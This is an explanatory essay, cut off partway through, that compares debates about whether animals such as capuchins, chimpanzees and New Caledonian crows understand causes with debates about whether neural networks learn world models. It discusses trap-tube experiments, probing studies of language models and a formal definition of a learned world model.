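# What the dispute over animal causal understanding teaches about crediting AI systems with world models

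## What are the disputes about animals and about AI?

The trap-tube is a test of whether an animal understands cause and effect. Comparative psychologists, who study how different species perceive, learn and solve problems, have used versions of it since the 1990s. Its results are part of a long dispute over whether monkeys, apes and crows that solve physical problems know why their solutions work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar dispute about neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They disagree about whether a network that predicts its data accurately contains a model of whatever produced the data, or only many rules of thumb.

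The apparatus is a narrow, transparent, horizontal tube with a hole in the middle of its floor and a small trap under the hole. Food lies inside the tube, out of reach and to one side of the hole, and the animal has a stick that fits into either end. If the food is to the left of the hole, a stick inserted from the right passes over the hole and pushes the food out of the left end. A stick inserted from the left pushes the food over the hole, and the food drops into the trap and is lost.

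Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave this problem to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube with a stick. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three performed at chance, getting the food about half the time. The fourth, known as Rb, improved with practice and succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials.

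That score alone isn't enough to tell what Rb had learned. A monkey that knew unsupported things fall would look for the hole and push the food away from it. But a monkey that knew nothing about falling could do equally well by following the rule "put the stick in at the end farther from the food", which gives the correct end every time as long as the hole is in the middle.

Moving the hole distinguishes between the two explanations. If a tube is 60 centimetres long, with the hole 15 centimetres from the left end and the food at 20 centimetres, the right end is farther from the food, and a push from the right sends the food into the trap. Visalberghi and Limongelli ran further tests on the monkey Rb and concluded that it was using the distance rule. Rb took no account of where the trap was or whether it could still catch anything.

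Rb's rule rests on a contingency, a regular link between a cue or action and an outcome. An animal can learn such a link without knowing why it holds. Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between events according to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes its two textbook forms. In one, a dog that regularly hears a bell before being fed starts to salivate at the bell alone. In the other, a cat in a puzzle box tries various movements until one happens to open the box, and over many trials it makes that movement sooner, without needing to know how the latch works.

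Chimpanzees did somewhat better on the tube. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that two of five chimpanzees solved it, and used follow-up tests to rule out the distance rule. They favoured the explanation that the two animals understood how their action produced the outcome. Völter and Call (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, are more cautious about these early results. The successful chimpanzees did adjust when the trap moved, but animals that mastered the tube needed 50 to 200 trials, which is enough to learn a better rule, such as "move the food away from the hole". An animal can follow that rule wherever the hole is without any notion of falling.

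### Povinelli's thesis and the case against it

Daniel Povinelli's book *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000) turned this sort of doubt into a general claim about chimpanzees. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, credit Visalberghi's experiments as the main inspiration for it. The evidence came from 27 experiments over five years with seven chimpanzees in Louisiana, according to Allen's review *A skeptic's progress* (2002).

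Povinelli argues that chimpanzees are excellent at tracking regularities among things they can perceive, but do not explain those regularities by causes that nobody can perceive, such as gravity or force. The book stated this cautiously. *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020) quotes a passage as the book's central idea, in which chimpanzees "appear to know very little (if anything)" about unobservable phenomena, and interpreting events through such causes "may be" a human specialization.

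Povinelli distinguishes first-order relations, which hold among things as perceived, from higher-order relations, which are defined by abstract roles and can unite cases that look nothing alike. Contact between a stick and a piece of food is a first-order relation. Povinelli and Henley use gravity to illustrate the difference. Many animals follow the path of an unsupported object and act on what they see. A person can also use a higher-order relation to understand a dropped cup, a river and the orbit of the Moon as examples of the same idea.

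Povinelli describes a chimpanzee called Candy, who crushes a mango with a coconut, and insists that nobody can explain her behaviour without crediting her with a mind rather than a bundle of reflexes. Candy plans, and she keeps track of objects when she looks away from them. Having learned to crack a pecan, she knows what to do with a walnut, so her categories are abstract enough to cover new cases. But Povinelli doubts that she has any concept of the force that crushes the mango.

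Amanda Seed and Josep Call are among the chief opponents of this view. In *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011), Seed, Hanus and Call argue that Povinelli's two categories omit a level between them. An animal may know that solid things block each other, or that pulling one end of a continuous object brings the other end along. They call this structural knowledge. It goes beyond how a scene looks but does not require language or symbols. They think apes and the crow family have it in at least some situations.

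Seed and colleagues' evidence includes an experiment in which six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between two strings with food tied to the far ends. One string was whole and the other had a five-centimetre gap. Eight of the twelve apes learned to pull the whole one. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the real strings, and the experimenters stuck a whole and a broken piece of string on top of the lid, directly above the real ones. The visible cue was almost the same and predicted the food just as well, yet none of the apes learned to use it in 100 trials. Seed and colleagues argue that if the apes had merely been associating the sight of a gap with failure, they should have learned both versions.

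This is good evidence against the learning of arbitrary cues, but it is less clear that it counts against Povinelli's thesis. A string on top of a lid does not visibly touch the food underneath, so an ape that attends to perceived contact, a first-order relation, would have no reason to use it either. Povinelli's chimpanzees had trouble when contact was hard to see. They failed to avoid a broken tool if its two pieces lay with their ends aligned, even after being shown what each tool did. Seed and colleagues reply that lapses of attention or memory could explain the failure.

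The opponents also think that the trap-tube test underestimates apes. Seed, Call and colleagues gave eight chimpanzees a trap problem that needed no stick (*Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, 2009). All eight solved it, in 40 to 100 trials, and one went on to solve two further tasks that had no visual cue in common. Völter and Call suggest that using a stick overloads an ape's attention, because the ape must watch how the stick meets the food and how the food meets the surface at the same time. Forty trials is still a lot for an animal that is said to understand what a hole does, and one chimpanzee is weak evidence for a claim about the species. But the result does show that having to use a stick caused part of the apes' difficulty with the tube.

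The field had not settled the matter two decades after the book. In *Twenty Years after Folk Physics for Apes*, Vonk (2020) thought that researchers seemed more willing than before to credit animals with higher-order thinking. But Vonk, who had worked in Povinelli's laboratory, read the new studies in a special journal issue on the subject as confirming Povinelli's scepticism.

### Networks that predict

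An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it works. The network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 1 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron would pass 0.5 to the next layer. The numbers that the network computes this way between input and output are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

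Training consists of finding good weights. A language model learns by predicting text, which the software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A well-trained model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Chatbots then go through further training on sample conversations and people's rankings of answers.

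The loss depends only on the prediction, much as getting the food out of the tube depends only on which end the stick enters. The training procedure does not specify how the network should get its predictions right. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, which confuses the objective that shaped the system with a full description of what it does. For the same reason, low loss does not by itself show that the network understands anything.

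One possibility is that the network has a world model, meaning that it internally represents the state or workings of whatever produces its inputs and uses that representation to produce its outputs. The other is that it combines many heuristics, local rules that give right answers in some cases without representing the underlying process. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), describes a network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. In its training photographs, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network learned a rule similar to Rb's distance rule: it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

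The best-known evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and turn over their opponent's. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on written lists of moves. They believed it had learned to represent the board, because they could read the positions of the discs from its activations and because changing those activations changed its next move to suit the altered board. Millière and Buckner regard this as perhaps the most compelling case, though they add that later analyses of the same network found something closer to a "bag of heuristics".

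Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the much broader claim that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text well enough ends up with a compressed representation of the world behind it. Mitchell places the computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun on the opposing side, which holds that language models succeed largely by approximate retrieval from a vast memorized store. Mitchell's own doubt is narrower. She accepted that models might contain something like maps, but in early 2025 knew of little evidence for detailed causal models that could simulate what would happen next. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

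The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further than the other sceptics. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he argues that language models keep no stable, updatable record of the things they talk about. In his favourite example, models could recite the rules of chess correctly but then broke them in the middle of a game. The illegal moves he cites came from mid-2025 systems such as OpenAI's o3, so they are weak evidence about anything built since. He also argues that nobody can point to where a network stores its information about a given person, as one can with a database. That is true regardless of when the network was built, but it shows only that the network has no explicit record of the kind a programmer would design. Marcus calls the Othello result the only solid one he has seen on the other side.

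The sceptics in the two disputes doubt different things. Povinelli accepts that chimpanzees have a lasting representation of the objects around them but doubts that they have concepts of hidden causes. Marcus doubts that language models have even a lasting representation, though he credits ants with internal models because a wandering ant keeps a running estimate of its position and can head straight home.

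### Proposals to test AI as psychologists test animals

In 2019, Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Marta Halina presented the Animal-AI Testbed, which gave artificial agents 300 tasks drawn from animal research, including detours and tool use, in a simulated three-dimensional world. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2020 that animal research offered well-understood tests that need no language, and a path towards machines with common sense about objects, space and causes. When Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared agents with children aged six to ten in 2022, the two groups navigated about equally well, but the children were better at harder tasks, such as keeping track of hidden objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this work as the possible start of a comparative science that includes machines.

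In 2019, Henry Shevlin and Halina urged researchers to take care when describing AI with rich psychological terms, such as "awareness" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others). Some of these terms have moral implications. Calling a system aware, for instance, may suggest that it matters how people treat it, even when the researcher means something more technical.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues for fairer comparisons of animals and machines with humans. He points out that psychologists have guarded against the temptation to see human thought in animals for more than a century, but have only recently begun to worry about the opposite mistake. He calls one form of this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against a flattering and false picture of how people think.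 For example, critics often complain that neural networks need millions of examples where a child needs one. Buckner replies that a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles and may replay the experience in sleep, which could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give equal weight to crediting a system with too little ability (under-attribution) and too much (over-attribution), with examples of each from animal and AI research. Under-attribution happened with dogs, which seemed unable to follow a hidden object until researchers realized that the container used to move it was distracting them. It also happened with language models, which seemed bad at adding large numbers partly because of how they split text into tokens. A model may receive "100" as a single token,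 which makes the digits in a sum like 100100100 + 999999 hard to line up. Over-attribution happened with Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner. The AI example is image classifiers that rival people on ordinary photographs but fail on copies with changes too small for a person to notice.

That last example is more open to dispute than the horse. Buckner had already argued that altered images do not prove that a network's vision is alien or superficial. Experimenters have made altered pictures that mislead people too. A classifier also usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer that something looks like a dog but is not one.

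## What is claimed when an animal or a network is credited with a model?

Whether someone has credited an animal or a network with too much depends on what they mean by the claim. "The chimpanzee understands the trap" and "the network has a world model" are each short for a longer claim, and people often argue without noticing that they would spell it out differently. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) spelled it out for animals in *Darwin's mistake*, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) did so for networks in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. The two standards differ so much that a network could meet the 2025 one by using the same rule that counted against the monkey Rb.

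### The claim about animals

Penn and colleagues call their view the relational reinterpretation hypothesis. They think that many animals represent first-order relations, but that only humans reinterpret these in terms of roles, as higher-order relations. The claim applies to kinship, maps, analogies, language and the understanding of other minds, as well as to tools.

Honeybees use remembered landmarks to find their way home, and scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and when. A jay can also update its memory of one hiding place without muddling the rest. Penn and colleagues think such findings rule out the traditional associative account of animal minds, but they deny that animals have three abilities they regard as marks of higher-order thought.

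Keeping types and tokens apart means distinguishing a role or kind (the type) from an individual that fills it (the token). In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover, and anyone who understands the sentence can put Mary in that role instead and see that the relation is the same. People also form categories from roles alone, so a hammer and a sieve both count as tools even though they look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think that animals rely on features, so a monkey might recognise mothers by their sex and their behaviour towards infants without placing them in a scheme of kinship.

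Another is representing hierarchical structure, in which relations are themselves related. Being someone's grandmother means being the mother of one of their parents. Some matching tests seem to show that animals can relate relations. An animal shown two identical objects has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, and apes, baboons and even pigeons have passed versions of this test. But Penn and colleagues point to an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. So did the baboons when the two icons were identical, but they fell to chance when the icons differed.

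A learner that only measured variety would make this mistake. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, is zero for identical icons however many there are. It is 4 bits for 16 different icons but only 1 bit for two, which is easier to confuse with zero. Four subjects is a tiny sample, but a baboon that understood "different" as a relation would have no obvious reason to fail in such a lopsided way.

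The remaining ability is seeing that some relations imply others. If Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, then Abe is taller than Charles. For any transitive relation R,

R(a, b) and R(b, c) imply R(a, c)

whatever a, b and c are. Fish can do part of this. In one experiment, male fish watched fights among five rivals, in which A beat B, B beat C and so on. They later spent more time near D than near B, though they had never seen those two fight. Penn and colleagues accept that associative learning alone does not explain this. They object that the fish only had to work out which rival was safer for themselves, and that nobody has shown a fish using the same logic about other relations.

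Penn and colleagues do not require an animal to state a theory of gravity. They describe people's everyday theories of causes as tacit, and they report that three-year-olds solve the trap-tube within a few trials. They also think a neural network can have the higher-order abilities, though they say these are hard to build. As proof, they offer a model called LISA, in which artificial neurons bind a role to whatever fills it by firing together.

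They also separate causes that happen to be out of sight, which they agree animals can learn about, from causes that nobody could ever see. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, proposes testing this difference in three steps:

1. The animal infers that a hidden object is still there.
2. It infers a hidden mechanism. For example, a person walks into a hide, a stick later moves at an opening, and the animal infers that the person is moving it.
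3. It infers a cause that is unobservable in principle, such as gravity.

Taylor objects that many experiments jump from visible cues straight to gravity or force. An animal that fails might have trouble with anything it cannot see, so he recommends running all three steps with versions of the same apparatus. In his reading, the work on New Caledonian crows provides no evidence yet for the third step.

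He also shows how easy it is to be wrong about which cause an animal has understood. A crow that has pressed a platform with its beak to get food may later drop a stone on it when the platform is out of reach. The crow may have understood that the platform needs force, which is a higher-order relation, or only that something has to touch it, which is a first-order one. The two kinds of understanding would lead to different behavior only if the crow had to choose between a heavy object and a light one.

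### A definition for networks

Kenneth Li, who led the work on Othello, and his co-authors say they had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. They wanted a definition that experimenters could apply to a real network.

The world W is whatever produces the network's data. For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a living room with the robot in it. An observation function α turns the state of the world into an input, as the robot's camera does. The network is a function f from inputs to outputs, here from camera images to motor commands.

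The next step is to cut the network at one of its layers. The part before the cut, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the part after it, f₂, turns the activations into the output:

f = f₂ ∘ f₁

The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right acts first. Z is the space of all possible activations at the cut.

The model M is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to find that position. Someone could measure it in the room, and φ₁ stands for the function from the room to the result. Or they could take a camera image, run it through the first part of the network and apply a probe, g, to the activations. Z contains the model if both ways give the same answer:

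φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Real networks satisfy this only approximately. Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case the model explains only part of what the network does.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. If g could be any function, an experimenter could choose one complicated enough to do all the computation itself, and the network would get the credit. So φ₁ and g must both come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Usually g is a weighted sum of activations. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, φ₁ can be a judgement that a person makes quickly.

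In 2017, for example, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The world W is the reviewers and their feelings, α is the process of writing a review, and M is whether the reviewer is pleased. A human labeller supplies φ₁, and g reads off the neuron's value.

Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read it straight from the input. This condition fails more often than one might expect. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a long enough series of single measurements usually contains a smoothly distorted copy of a system's whole state. For a pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed, five successive measurements are enough. A network given those measurements would have to learn little to contain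 a copy of the pendulum's state.

The model is "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment somewhere. It is more interesting that a network trained only to predict characters also represents it.

A "causal" world model affects the output. The network wrote positive text when the researchers held the sentiment neuron at one, and negative text when they held it at zero. The model is not "causally complete", because the neuron does not determine the next character by itself. This use of "causal" is likely to confuse readers, because a causal world model in this sense need not represent any causes. The sentiment neuron, for example, affects the text but doesn't represent why the reviewer is pleased.

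Finally, a world model may be "local", meaning that it works only for some states of the world. Jacob Andreas and colleagues trained probes on language models that read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) reports that the probes recovered a beaker's full state about 76% of the time. Assuming that nothing ever changed would have given 63%, so the models tracked the pouring to some extent, but not very well. Nobody had shown that this representation did anything when the text was about something else.

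Perfect performance is not enough to credit a system with a model. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts the board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. There are fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, so the table is easy to store, and the program never makes a mistake. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. As with Rb, the question is how the system gets its answers, partly because that affects what it will do in new situations.

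### A map made of words

Li and colleagues single out one well-known result as needing more work before it counts as a learned world model. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. On names not used in training, it was between 0.88 and 0.91. For places within New York City, the best R² was 0.36.

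Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the network might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's position from its own training data and put every town at the centre of its country, so the world map would come from the probe and not from the network. They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. Their error measure was the share of places that the probe puts closer to a town's true location than it puts the town itself, which would be 50% by chance. The error rose from about 7% to about 16%. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the network represents location itself.

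Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name, so no network processed the name. R² was still 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors made for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model than those in the Llama-2 family. Llama-2 did better, but mostly at getting the country right. Within countries, neither the word vectors nor the networks ordered places well. This brings back Gurnee and Tegmark's own worry, because a list of countries and their positions would produce much the same result.

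Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why counting words can produce a map. Suppose that how often two words appear together depends on how common each one is and on the distance between the things they name:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between i and j)

Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, and C is a function that gets smaller with distance. The months are the simplest case, since the distance between two months is the number of months from one to the other around the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such counts consist of waves. For month number m, the two largest components are proportional to

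cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m)

which puts the twelve months evenly around a circle, with December next to January. Years form a curve in the same way and places form a surface, and a linear probe can recover the year or the coordinates from the waves. Large language models contain the same shapes. The circle even survived when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words, such as those for seasonal weather, also vary with the time of year.

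The map is still real. The words follow a geographical pattern because the places do, so a network that picks up the pattern has learned something about geography. But it could learn this using only regularities among words, much as Povinelli's chimpanzees could learn where food goes using only regularities among things they see.

The map also does not clearly fail Li and colleagues' condition, under which a model counts as learned if nobody could read it simply from the input. The input here is just a place name, whereas the word counts come from the whole training text. Barenholtz, and Karkada and colleagues, show that very simple learning would be enough to get much of the map.

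In *muddles about models*, Marcus denies that Gurnee and Tegmark found a map, and complains that their plot puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic. This complaint is weak, because an inaccurate map is still a map. He also says that correlations are not a causal model, but Gurnee and Tegmark had already said that their maps were not a "dynamic causal world model".

### The trap-tube under both standards

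Imagine a network that receives a picture of a trap-tube 60 centimetres long and outputs the end where the stick should go in, "left" or "right". It has trained on tubes with the hole in the middle and has learned Rb's distance rule. Its activations encode the distance of the food from the left end. If the distance is under 30 centimetres, the network outputs "right", and otherwise "left".

Let M be that distance. An experimenter can measure it on the tube with a ruler, which gives φ₁, and can read it from the activations with a linear probe, which is g. The two agree, so the network contains a world model. The model is emergent, because nobody can recover a distance in centimetres from the answer "right" alone. It is causal, because if the food is at 20 centimetres and the experimenter changes the activations so that the probe reads 40, the output switches from "right" to "left". It is also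 causally complete, because the distance alone determines the output.

Whether the model is learned depends on the camera. If the camera never moves and the food is a single bright pixel in a row of dark ones, multiplying each pixel's brightness by its position and adding up the results gives the distance. This is a linear function of the input, so the network does not meet the condition. If the camera angle changes from picture to picture, no single sum of this kind works, and the network meets the condition.

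So a network can satisfy all these conditions without representing the hole. Such a network would fail if the hole were moved, as Rb's rule does. A better network might represent the positions of both the food and the hole, and push the food away from the hole. That would be a more useful world model, but it would still describe only the current state of the tube. It would not have to represent what happens to food over a hole, let alone why.

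Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions and describe their criteria as relatively weak. Penn and colleagues would require much more. The rule "push the food away from the hole" uses a first-order relation between two things the animal can see. An animal that understood the higher-order relation would treat the floor of the tube as one of many things that can act as a support, such as a table or a branch. It would see that a hole in the tube and a gap in a table pose the same danger, though they look different, and that turning the tube over so that the hole is on top makes the food safe.

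Nobody in the animal dispute denies that animals have world models by the weaker standard. Li and colleagues mention place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that help it navigate by representing where it is. Povinelli's description of Candy, the chimpanzee with the coconut, also implies a world model in this sense. The claims that a network has a world model and that a chimpanzee does not understand the trap can therefore both be true, even if the chimpanzee represents far more than the network does.

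### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas suggests that being a model is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is what one can find out from it. His example is the solar system. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with planets on moving arms, can predict the next eclipse. But its gears are built for the planets' actual orbits, so someone who wanted to know what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places would have to take it apart. A full physical simulation can answer that question too, but it needs much more computing and a more complicated set-up. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes an earlier version of the scale that starts lower, with a table of stored answers.

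The orrery predicts the planets' movements correctly without representing gravity. An animal that could simulate in its mind what the food would do next might also predict correctly without representing gravity. Prediction, even by simulation, therefore does not show that the animal has the kind of concept Povinelli has in mind.

Mitchell points out that a map or an orrery is useful only to someone who can read it, and asks what does the reading inside a brain or a network. Li and colleagues' definition provides a partial answer for networks. The reader is f₂, the part of the network after the cut, and the causal condition tests whether f₂ uses the model at all.

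In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries. He and his colleagues had edited a model's activations so that it treated Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The edit did not change what the model represented about Google, and Andreas compared it to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere. He thought models might answer harder questions if they could write out intermediate steps, which the leading models now do routinely.

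Many AI researchers use "world model" for something nearer the top of this scale. Quanta Magazine describes it as an internal representation that an AI system uses to evaluate decisions before acting on them. A network could meet Li and colleagues' definition without being able to evaluate decisions in this way.

The table below ranks the claims by strength, but only roughly, since a system might predict well in one situation and lose track of a hidden object in another.

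| Claim about the system | Example with the trap-tube | Example with a network |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a regularity | Puts the stick in at the end farther from the food | Calls a skin lesion malignant if there is a ruler in the picture |
| It represents the current state | Represents where the food and the hole are | Represents where cities are |
| It infers something hidden | Knows that food is still inside an opaque tube, or that an unseen person is moving the stick | Keeps track of what is in a beaker after several pourings |
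| It predicts what happens next | Expects food that reaches the hole to drop | Predicts the next eclipse from the planets' usual orbits |
| It represents what would change if something were altered | Expects the food to be safe if the tube is upside down | Works out the new orbits if Earth and Mars changed places |
| It represents a law | Treats the trap, a gap in a table and a dropped cup as cases of gravity | Uses one law of gravity for both falling cups and orbits |

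## What does success or failure on a changed problem show?

Two explanations of an animal's success can both fit every trial so far but predict different results on the next one. More trials with the hole in the middle could not have distinguished Rb's distance rule from an understanding of holes. Experimenters have to change the problem so that the explanations predict different results. In a transfer test, the new problem has the same causal structure as a mastered one but looks different. An animal that learned only how the old problem looked should fail, and one that learned how it works should succeed.

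### Crows and traps

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild, so they are good candidates for causal understanding. In 2009 Alex Taylor and colleagues tested whether six of them could use a stick to pull meat out of a tube with two traps. The meat could fall through a hole into one trap, but it slid safely past the other. Over 150 trials, three crows learned to avoid the hole. Taylor reviews what these three did when the problem changed.

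The crows might have been relying on an irrelevant feature that marked the side to avoid, such as the blue rim of the hole. The experimenters removed such features in several new versions of the tube, and the crows still got the meat.

The experimenters also turned the tube upside down. The hole was now on top, so the meat couldn't fall into it and could come out of either end. A crow following the rule "keep the meat away from the hole" would still have avoided the hole, but none of the three crows significantly preferred either end.

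The three crows that had solved the tube then tried the trap-table, where they chose between two pieces of meat, one of them behind a trap. The table looks very different from the tube, yet all three solved it. Eleven other crows tried the table, including the three that had failed with the tube, and none did better than chance. So the solvers were probably using something they had learned from the tube, rather than an inborn dislike of holes.

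These crows did much more than Rb did. They behaved as an animal with a higher-order concept of support would, but a first-order relation could also explain their behavior. In the original tube and on the table, the meat is about to cross a visible break in the surface it slides on, while in the upside-down tube that surface has no break. Taylor asks whether the crows knew only about the visible surface or also about gravity, which they could not see.

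Another tube suggested that the crows' understanding was superficial. It had two holes, but only one had a base under it. Meat pulled over that hole was trapped, while meat pulled over the other fell straight through. The crows failed to work out which hole to avoid. Taylor and colleagues concluded in 2009 that the birds knew a causal regularity about meat and holes but had not inferred gravity as the mechanism behind it. They argued that a crow with this deeper understanding would have seen the hole and the base as two effects of the same mechanism, and would have paid attention to the base without training.

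This is weaker evidence than it looks. Both holes make the meat fall, so a crow that knew about falling would still have had to work out where the meat would land and whether it could reach it. The result also comes from only three birds, which had spent many trials learning that holes were bad. Still, the crows' knowledge of traps was clearly narrower than their success on the table suggested.

Great apes did worse than the crows at applying a solution from one task to another. In 2008 Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares gave gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a trap-tube and a trap-table. The apes could solve both, but showed no sign that learning one helped them with the other. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* reports that the experimenters considered whether the apes had missed the analogy between the tasks or had not understood the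 principle behind them. But an ape that already knew what happens to food over a gap could have solved the second task without drawing an analogy to the first.

### Judging weight and knowing what it does

*How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of whether crows that drop stones onto a platform understand force or only contact. Twelve wild-caught crows each learned to collapse a platform with their beaks, and did so 30 times. The experimenters then put the platform out of reach at the bottom of a tube and laid out ten blocks, five weighing 15 grams and five weighing 1 gram, which was too light to collapse the platform. The heavy and light blocks had different colours, and the crows had already handled both.

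Only two of the twelve crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block and then stopped, and the other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials. Neilands and colleagues call this the "weight inattention error", which is the mistake one would expect from a bird that was only trying to make contact.

The experimenters then trained the other eleven crows to drop a stone onto the platform and offered them the blocks again. These crows picked up a heavy block first on 125 of 140 trials, and three never chose wrongly. So crows can tell the blocks apart and resist the light ones, but before the training they seem not to have known that weight mattered.

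Taylor counts this as clear evidence of the error, but most of the evidence comes from one young crow. Neilands and colleagues point out that both birds that dropped blocks were juveniles, and that an adult might have paid attention to weight. They add that the crows may not have had a concept of contact. A crow may have pushed a block into the tube to extend its reach, and let go when the block turned out to be too short.

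Some of the same crows gave a very different impression in a later study, *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* (Jelbert, Miller and colleagues, 2019). The experimenters trained twelve crows to drop objects into a tube for meat. Six got meat only for heavy objects and six only for light ones. The experimenters then hung two unfamiliar objects, one light and one heavy, on strings in front of an electric fan, where the crows could watch but not touch them. When the fan was on, the light object blew about and the heavy one stayed still.

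Two or three hours later, each crow chose between the two objects. The crows touched the right one first in 35 of 48 tests when the fan had been on. When it had been off, they did so in 23 of 48, about what guessing would produce. On the first test with the fan on, 11 of the 12 crows chose correctly, so they had not learned during the experiment that movement was a useful cue. A liking for things that move can't explain this either, because half the birds had to choose the object that had stayed still.

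Jelbert and colleagues argue that the crows inferred a single property, weight, which explained both how an object moved in the wind and whether it would earn them meat. They see this as evidence against Povinelli's claim that only humans understand weight as a cause. But they are unsure what "weight" meant to the crows. The crows may have understood it only as how easily an object moves, and had no expectation about whether the object would sink or float.

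Povinelli answers results of this kind in his 2012 book *World without Weight*, which Buckner reviews in *In Search of Balance*. Chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts by weight, and he thinks a sense of the effort needed to lift the stones is enough to explain this. A crow could likewise have learned in the wild that things that flutter in the wind feel light in the beak. It would then be linking one perception with another, which doesn't require any idea of weight as a hidden cause.

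The results from the fan and the platform are compatible, because a crow may be good at judging how heavy something is without knowing how weight affects a platform. Jelbert and colleagues similarly suggest that the earlier crows may have misunderstood the apparatus rather than weight in general. They add that dropping a light block didn't disadvantage those birds, since they could drop a heavy one afterwards.

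### A network that learned taxi routes

Researchers can test a network on far more changed problems than they can test a crow on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey listed the start, the destination and then the directions, such as "north" or "east". The networks learned to predict the next direction without being given a map.

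The networks did very well by ordinary measures. One trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and nearly every turn it predicted was possible. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time.

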